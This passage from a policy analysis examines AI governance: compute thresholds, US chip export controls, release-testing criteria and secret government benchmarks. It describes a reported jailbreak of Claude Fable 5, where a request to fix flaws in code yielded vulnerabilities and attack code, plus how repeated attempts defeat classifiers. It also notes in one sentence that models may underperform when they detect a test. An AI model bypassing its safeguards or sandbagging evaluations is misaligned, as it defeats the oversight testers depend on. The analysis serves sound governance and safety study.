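After about ten months, a developer could match the example model without reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. After two years, it would need barely a quarter of that amount. A developer could train a model as capable as Heron without exceeding California's threshold after one year.

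The study's 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match the example model's performance with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute after about a year and a half.

Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency gives more developers access to existing capabilities, but also lets the developers with the largest budgets reach new ones first. A fixed training threshold will therefore usually still cover the most capable models, but it will miss older capabilities once smaller developers can reproduce them with less compute. How much this matters depends on whether society has adapted in the meantime. For example, a model that could break into a hospital's computers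 in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028 if the hospital has not updated its software.

Regulators would therefore have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, which would eventually bring in university laboratories, or raise it to cover only frontier models. BIS chose to raise it, and made the adjustment automatic by exempting any model no more capable than the best open one from its control on model weights. Officials reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model if they could download a better one. This makes sense as a rule against theft, but it would be a poor rule for safety testing, because a closed model is still dangerous when an open one is equally dangerous.

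### What the count misses after training

Developers often improve a model after its main training run, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to hard problems. Most legal definitions of training compute include this work. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS also counted fine-tuning, but not the collection and preparation of data.

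Training thresholds can miss improvements made after the main training run, when an operation can improve a model much more than one during the run. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques for making such improvements. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 1% to improve it, the total is still below the EU threshold, but on some tasks the model might perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

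A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because it put more of its effort into post-training. Regulators who judged capability by training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

The training count excludes inference, the work of running a finished model. Each token takes about 2N operations, so the example model needs 4 × 10¹¹ per token and 4 × 10¹⁴ for a short answer of 1,000 tokens. If the model works through a million tokens before answering, it uses a thousand times as many operations and may correctly answer a hard question it would otherwise get wrong. The developer can allow this longer working time after launch without changing the training figure.

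Measuring training compute for each model separately can also miss what several models do together. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an opinion article on the secret US framework, De Mooy (2026) argues that important capabilities increasingly come from systems of agents that share information and use tools. On her account, part of the risk depends on what data and tools those agents can access, which training compute does not measure.

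### Compute as a first screen

De Mooy accepts all of these weaknesses but would still use compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk". She proposes that officials combine a threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for major changes after training, and that they have the authority to update the criteria. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler had similarly recommended using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

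Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Her evidence is a good reason not to treat 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as the point where danger begins. It is a weaker objection to using a threshold for screening, which can tolerate errors if their consequences are minor. In the EU, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to notify the Commission and run tests, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. The same errors would be unacceptable if companies could not release models above the threshold.

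Two other triggers avoid some of these problems and have their own.

California uses a revenue trigger, which applies to the company rather than the model, to keep its heavier duties for companies that can afford them. Accountants already check a company's revenue, and a developer can't reduce it by training more efficiently. But a laboratory with rich investors and no product has no revenue, however capable its model is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger based on a company's spending on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. That would cover a well-funded laboratory before its first sale, but it could still miss a small team that cheaply improves somebody else's open model.

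A capability trigger is the one most closely tied to the risk that concerns officials. If they are worried about cyberattacks, they can test how well a model carries them out. But the developer learns the result only after paying for training. Results also depend on the tools and time that testers give the model, and some models may perform below their ability when they detect a test. Another problem in the United States is that the benchmark for covered frontier models is classified.

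De Mooy proposes addressing the secrecy with an approach from older export controls. For decades the government published the key lengths at which encryption software needed a licence, but kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of automated cyber capability that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. Developers would have less certainty than a compute threshold gives them, but they could run similar tests before setting a launch date.

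| Trigger | When a developer knows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models, and gains made after training |
| Revenue | When it closes its accounts | Well-funded developers with few sales |
| Capability | After testing | Abilities that testers fail to draw out |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chip controls affect both training and inference, since companies need chips for both. The most detailed published scheme for controlling chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

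The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. Destinations fell into three groups:

| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the UK | Companies based there could generally buy without a licence if they certified how they would use the chips |
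| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

Countries in the middle group could increase their quotas by up to 100% if their governments gave security assurances. A buyer there could also get 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data-centre companies that passed a security review received a separate quota in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027. BIS set these quotas to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

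The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It did not cover open models and placed no new restriction on foreigners who used an American model over the internet. Lutnick restricted that use in June 2026 when he barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a developer that had planned around the text published in January 2025 would have had no warning.

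The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented predictability as one of the rule's aims and noted that the Export Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". Its web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), had a dashboard tracking how much of each country's quota officials had licensed. Few AI policies have told companies as much about what they would be allowed to do three years ahead.

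On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), criticised the rule for burdensome requirements and for damaging relations with dozens of countries that it had "downgraded" to a second tier. Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule. The Commerce Department promised to repeal it formally and replace it.

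Both took a year and a half. In the meantime, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the old rule, a worldwide licence requirement that officials had publicly promised not to enforce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office concluded that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which BIS had not done in this case.

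The Commerce Department's first attempt at a replacement was a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the discussions as preliminary.

### The H20 letter and the 15% share

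While the Diffusion Rule was still pending, officials also began to control chips by private letter. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for China to stay just outside the published limits, one of which began at a TPP of 2,400. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, but the chip moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which makes it useful for inference.

On 9 April 2025 the government informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing of 15 April, and said the government's reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. The letter addressed a weakness in the published rule, since Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under its thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also have closed the gap by adding a limit on memory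 bandwidth to the rule. That would have taken longer, but every chipmaker would have known the new limit.

The sudden change was expensive. Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. In its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, it reported:

- a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase obligations
- $2.5 billion of H20 sales that it could not ship in that quarter
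- an expected loss of about $8 billion in H20 revenue in the next quarter

These figures come from Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in showing that the control was costly. The lost sales are estimates of what customers would have bought. The $4.5 billion is firmer because it is an accounting charge for goods the company had already bought or committed to buy.

By August 2025 the government had changed its mind and begun to grant licences for the H20. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down to 15%. Nvidia confirmed in its next quarterly filing that officials expected 15%, but said that the government had not published a regulation requiring this and that the company had not yet shipped any H20s under the licences.

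The payment is hard to reconcile with the reason for the original control, which was that Chinese buyers might put H20s in a military supercomputer. They could still do so after the US Treasury received its 15%. Officials may have concluded by August that the risk was smaller than they had thought, or that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Either conclusion could justify a licence, but would not explain why the price was negotiable.

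### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and that the government would take 25%. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). BIS published the policy as a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a memory bandwidth limit. These thresholds were just high enough to include the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X.

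The January rule contained more than a price. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the quantity sold for use in the United States.
- Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
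- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The government collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips entered the United States for onward shipment. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie noted that the more favourable review appeared to depend on payment of this tariff. An exporter could therefore look up the conditions and the tariff rate, but could not tell how officials would decide an application that met them.

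The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 licences. Kessler had argued publicly that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Records that a House committee released in November show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, the total would be about 17 times the three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule had set for a country such as Brazil.

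Very few H200 chips reached Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips. Beijing reportedly also suspected that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its share. More buyers had licences by mid-July, but Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

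Sales later picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them to China and had left them out of its forecast. Nvidia did not explain the decision. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Harvey Jones, who had just become Nvidia's first chair, said the board knew that national security was reshaping the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

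### The rule of November 2026

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals mainly with remote access. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia.

Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s. Running for a year at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the licence requirement starts at a scale where a customer would need about a year to train a model that reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

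The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences for advanced chips, with an exception for qualifying American companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It also applies to chips already in place, so a foreign data centre operator that starts renting more than the permitted capacity to Chinese customers needs authorisation even if it bought the chips lawfully, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

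The new rule combines a published standard with case-by-case review. Anyone can check their chips against the 12 million figure. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials review applications above that figure "on a case-by-case basis". Where the published criteria do not require a licence, BIS can still use is-informed letters, like the one to Anthropic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule already applies, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

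Its most troubling feature for anyone who relies on published rules is BIS's reading of an older one. In 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. BIS now maintains that the wording covered rental all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by trade lawyers who clearly find the claim implausible. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could have read the 2023 text, seen the US government drop the Diffusion Rule in 2025 and concluded that its business was legal. That operator would now learn that, in BIS's view, it had been breaking the law for up to three years.

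### Published rules and negotiated licences

The history of chip controls is longer than that of controls on model releases, and it weakens the simple case for published standards. The Diffusion Rule was long, precise and public, and the government dropped it 118 days after publication. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS acknowledging in its November text that the rule "has never been enforced". Companies that had planned data centres around the rule's three-year quotas lost the basis for those plans. The government imposed the H20 restriction by private letter and reversed it after about the same length of time.

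Publication did affect how much the changes hurt companies. The Diffusion Rule gave them 120 days to comply, and when the government withdrew it, they lost some planning work but no stock. The H20 letter applied at once and left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of publication, because lifting a restriction usually hurts exporters less than imposing one. Still, a notice period for the H20 would have let Nvidia cancel orders and sell part of its stock, though Chinese customers could have used it to buy as many chips as possible.

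The Diffusion Rule was fragile mainly because one administration had written it alone and the next could stop enforcing it by press release. A statute would have been harder to abandon. The withdrawal also harmed security, since the government removed the old controls 18 months before it had new ones. In the meantime, Chinese companies could keep renting advanced chips abroad, regardless of how BIS now interprets the law at that time.

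Case-by-case licences have a different weakness, because a company that needs one can offer something in return. Nvidia lobbied for months and ended up with a revenue-sharing deal whose percentage the president negotiated in person. Smaller exporters have no comparable access. But officials can also use this flexibility to demand safeguards, as they did with some of the H200 conditions, such as customer screening. BIS published those conditions, but the 15% revenue share on the H20 never appeared in any regulation.

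### Electricity and the Texas pause

Data centres also need grid connections, so state and local authorities can limit new compute without relying on export law. Texas did this in August 2026, when it paused grid connections for data centres.

Texas already had published rules for large electricity users. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, sets conditions for sites that draw 75 megawatts or more, which is enough to run roughly 50,000 H100s with their cooling. These sites must, for example, pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection. A developer could plan a new site around the fee and the study, but it could not have planned for a discretionary pause.

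A grid pause is a blunt way to control AI. It does not affect models that developers have already trained, and a company can move its next data centre to another state. A grid authority also cannot tell from a site's power demand whether the chips will train a frontier model or recommend films.

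## What a model must show, and how much of the test can be public

Limits on chips or electricity can slow a developer down, but officials have to test a finished model to find out whether it is safe to release. They can measure three things, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5 was largely about which one mattered.

### What a release test can measure

In a test of capability without safeguards, the developer switches off the model's filters and may supply a version that it has not trained to refuse requests. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

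A test of safeguards measures how hard it is to get forbidden help from the version of the model that customers will use. Testers try to get past the safeguards and record how long they needed and what they obtained.

A test of added risk compares the model with what attackers already have, such as hacking tools and other AI models.

Capability tests and safeguard tests can give conflicting results. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic considered only Fable 5 fit for public release. A capability test without safeguards could not distinguish the two, while a safeguard test would.

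### One jailbreak, three verdicts

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the reported jailbreak as essentially a request to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it. Programmers make such requests every day. The verdict on what Amazon's researchers obtained in this way, several vulnerabilities and one piece of attack code, depends on the test:

| Measure | What the jailbreak shows | Verdict on Fable 5 |
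|---|---|---|
| Capability without safeguards | Little that is new, because Anthropic had already described the underlying model's abilities | Dangerous, with or without the jailbreak |
| Strength of safeguards | The classifiers let through a type of request that Anthropic had meant to block | Failed on one type of request |
| Added risk | Eight other models could produce the same attack code | No added risk shown |

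Officials mostly discussed what the model could do and how its safeguards had failed, while Anthropic's defence concerned how much risk this added. Both sides could therefore be right about the jailbreak and still disagree about the suspension.

However, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models only on the simple flaws Amazon reported. Someone who can get Fable 5 to search simple code might use the same wording on a web browser or a bank's software, where weaker models might find nothing. Testers would have to try the technique on these harder targets with both Fable 5 and the weaker models. Anthropic has not published such a comparison, and the government published no results.

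Officials may have had better evidence than they used. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the evaluations had little influence on what happened.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they reach into the requests that its classifiers block. Some of these requests are clearly harmful, such as asking for a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. The probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution form its "safety margin". Besides universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours, Anthropic distinguishes two lesser grades:

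- A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous requests.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour.

On 12 June Anthropic described the reported technique as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By 30 June, after studying the evidence for two weeks, it had placed all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 in the minor category. The change may be justified, but the grade depends on how one classifies the attack code. Anthropic rates searching for flaws as ambiguous and building a chain of exploits as harmful. Demonstrating one exploit falls somewhere between the two, and a developer grading jailbreaks of its own product has an incentive to choose the milder label.

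The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies would leave less room for this. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria, which would give mixed results for Amazon's technique:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. On Anthropic's evidence, this score would be low.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the technique works. Nobody has published enough to score this.
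- Ease of weaponization depends on the skill and number of attempts an attacker needs. If Anthropic's description of the technique is complete, the prompting was easy, but turning the result into a real attack might not be.
- Discoverability is how easily others can obtain the technique. This score would probably be high, since asking a model to fix code takes no specialist knowledge.

The published proposal does not explain how to combine the scores or which total should lead a developer or government to withdraw a model. Without these rules, officials and Anthropic could agree on every score and still disagree about what to do.

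### Three possible pass criteria

A government could require that a model have no known bypass, that testers find no universal bypass after a specified amount of effort, or that the model add no material risk. Each would sometimes block a model that is safe enough or pass one that is not.

"No known bypass" is the easiest criterion to state. Officials reportedly moved towards it in June, when they insisted on unbreakable safeguards. If Anthropic is right that no model can be fully resistant, a government that applied this criterion to every developer would halt all frontier releases. It would also have reason to doubt any model that passed, because the developer might not have looked for bypasses. Developers that searched hard and reported honestly would do worse than careless ones, and a company could get a rival's product withdrawn by reporting a trivial bypass.

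"No universal bypass found after a stated effort" rewards searching. The effort has to include the number of hours, the testers' skill, and their access to the model, because a weekend's work by amateurs proves very little. Even a large effort leaves considerable doubt. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries occur at random at a steady rate, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the hours spent:

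3 ÷ 3,000 hours = 1 discovery per 1,000 hours

A thousand attackers who each spent ten hours after launch would put in 10,000 hours, and at that rate could expect to find ten. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. Attackers also share new methods, so the rate may rise. A developer still needs to monitor and repair its model after it passes.

This criterion also leaves out narrow jailbreaks, some of which may be serious. An attacker who wants only to break into one type of industrial controller doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and several narrow ones might add up to a complete attack. A weak model, meanwhile, could fail because of a universal jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they don't already have.

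Under a "no material added risk" standard, officials would not withdraw a model for giving help that attackers can easily get elsewhere. But testers must also examine the alternatives, and the baseline can rise with each release. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last one on the market, officials may consider every step immaterial, even though ten releases multiply the danger by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). A fixed reference point would prevent this, but it would become unrealistic as the market changed. The standard also favours followers, because the first developer to reach a capability can fail the test while a later competitor with the same capability passes.

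| Criterion | Likely to block wrongly | Likely to pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No known bypass | Almost any model that experts examine closely | Models that few people have tested |
| No universal bypass after stated effort | Weak models with weak safeguards | Models with a serious narrow bypass, or a universal one found later |
| No material added risk | The first model with a new capability, even if its safeguards are strong | Models that are each only slightly worse than the last |

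A stated-effort test is the best of these for deciding on general release, provided that officials apply it only to models whose capabilities are dangerous without safeguards. Added risk is a better guide for responding to a bypass found after launch. If officials had used the two tests this way, a finding like Amazon's would have led to urgent tests on harder targets, and to a suspension only if Fable 5 clearly outperformed the other models.

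A percentage pass mark would have to specify both the number of attempts and the harm from one success. China's filing test lets a chatbot answer up to 5% of the questions it should refuse. That may be tolerable for offensive text, but an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts using Amazon's technique, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. Repeated attempts might also expose the user to monitoring.

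### Why a government might keep its test secret

There are three reasonable justifications for classifying the benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Developers could train a model on published questions to make it score well or badly without changing it in any way that matters. Published results could show attackers which requests get past a safeguard. A test written by the NSA might also reveal which hacking techniques the agency knows or which foreign systems interest it.

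Scale AI made the first of these arguments when it released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with CAISI. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments need their own. Scale sells AI evaluations, so it benefits if governments agree. Still, DualChem shows that a test can be partly public. Scale withheld data but disclosed that the test has 600 questions, what they cover, who reviewed them, and how about 30 models performed. Typical models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they usually answered it.

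Public tests also become too easy quickly. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and the best model at the time solved 17.5% of them without hints. Anthropic later reported 35.9% for a model released in February 2025 and 76.5% for one released that September, with ten attempts at each task. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost all of them, with 30 attempts at each. The growing number of attempts exaggerates the progress, but after about 18 months Cybench could no longer separate the strongest models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, lasted longer. The best models scored below 10% when it appeared in January 2025, and Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro still scored only 37.5% that November.

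Keeping the test secret stops developers from training on the questions, but the test still becomes useless once models can do everything in it. The NSA will therefore have to replace its tasks regularly. If it makes them harder without adjusting the passing score, it will raise the standard without anyone outside noticing.

### The NSA as author and judge of the test

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects to the NSA's control of the secret test. Its memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, points out that the agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The NSA might designate a harmless model and delay it needlessly, or miss a dangerous one. Developers cannot examine the test or verify that officials apply it equally to competing firms.

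The order has the NSA write the benchmark with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury is not an obvious source of hacking expertise either. So the objection is stronger in practice than the order's wording suggests.

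Liu proposes that research centres funded by the Defense Department run the classified tests. They would report whether a model exceeds the threshold or is "undetermined", and the NSA's director would still decide. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year, at least three times CAISI's annual budget. The centres would have no financial reason to please developers, since their contracts restrict outside work. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would pay for the tests and the NSA is part of it. The centres could still catch technical mistakes, but an official who wanted a particular result could influence both them and the NSA's director.

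### Public thresholds with classified methods

De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the questions classified, which would answer much of the case for secrecy. She cites the key lengths in encryption controls and the performance figures for chips as precedents.

US export rules have long set a threshold of 56 bits for the keys used in common types of encryption. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A software company can read the key length from its own design, and a chipmaker can calculate a chip's processing performance before manufacturing it. Neither company needs to know what the NSA can decrypt or how the government assesses foreign supercomputers.

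Both figures were imperfect measures of risk. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days, so a key of that length no longer gave much protection. A long key also gives little protection if the software that uses it has a serious flaw. But even when a limit was set at the wrong level, exporters could tell whether their products were within it.

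A capability threshold cannot give them the same certainty, because a model's measured capability depends on the test conditions. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves about 5% of them. With 14 attempts it solves about 51% and crosses the threshold, and with 50 it solves about 92%. Better tools or more working time could also change the result. The government would therefore have to publish the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the amount of human help along with the score.

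Two sets of hacking tasks may differ greatly in difficulty, whereas a bit is the same in every encryption program. A developer that scored 40% on its own tasks could not be sure of scoring below 50% on the NSA's. Reasonable testers could also disagree about how to apply OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level, including which systems are "hardened" and how many count as "many".

Officials could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing retired tasks with reference scores for several known models. A developer could run the same tasks and see whether its new model scored above or below a familiar one. Officials could also define a band around the threshold in which a review is likely but not certain. A company whose model was near the threshold would still need an official decision, but one whose model was far below it could plan a launch without waiting.

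The NSA can also publish its evidence standard while keeping its methods secret. A rule that officials must reproduce a bypass, test it on several tasks, and compare the results with other available models reveals no intelligence technique. Had such a rule been public in the Fable 5 case, Anthropic would have known what officials needed to establish before they acted and which experiments could change their minds.

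### What CAISI publishes

Publishing results is a separate decision from publishing the test. CAISI used to publish some results. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the change of administration, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings from technical evaluation* dates to 30 September 2025. NIST also published findings on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026.

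The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the executive order. The report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the White House said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and work closely together.

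Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI resume publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American companies about insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd also supported a role for the NSA, so he evidently did not think national security required CAISI to stop publishing.

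During the halt, on 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute still published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares the Chinese model with others on ExploitBench. But publication did not generally resume after the agencies finished the review framework in August, even though the halt had been tied to that work. That month, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

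The Kimi K3 assessment makes it hard to accept that security requires keeping all test results secret. If officials can safely publish the results of cyber tests on a Chinese model, they can probably publish something similar about an American one. They have more reason to be careful before an American model is released, because the tests may involve the developer's trade secrets and unfinished safeguards, but that reason weakens after launch.

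British testers' findings also reach the public through developers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. These documents can't replace a government report, because developers choose what to include. But they show that developers can disclose some results of outside testing without publishing instructions for an attack.

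For Fable 5, CAISI could have published how many hours its researchers spent attacking the old and new safeguards, which kinds of requests got through, and whether any bypass gave more help than other models did. Outsiders could then have judged whether the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" without seeing the prompts.

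## Legal powers, reasons and appeal

Lutnick used export-control law to act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That law exempts officials from most of the procedure that other regulators must follow, so he did not have to publish test results or show them to Anthropic before acting. Lawyers dispute whether the law covers a model that customers use only over the internet.

### How export law reached a hosted model

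The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export", even though the technology has not left the country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

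An is-informed letter takes effect at once, without BIS first writing a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and public restrictions often followed. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

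Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach certain foreign military-intelligence services. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names services in ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick used this rule to cut off users in Canada, Japan and Britain as well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. Officials could answer that a spy can pose as a Canadian customer, so a narrower order would have been easy to evade.

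The other provision, section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, concerns emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. As published on FindLaw, the section allows "interim controls", including a notice to one person that an export needs a licence. But these controls are for technology that the government has already identified as essential to national security, through an interagency process that includes public comment.

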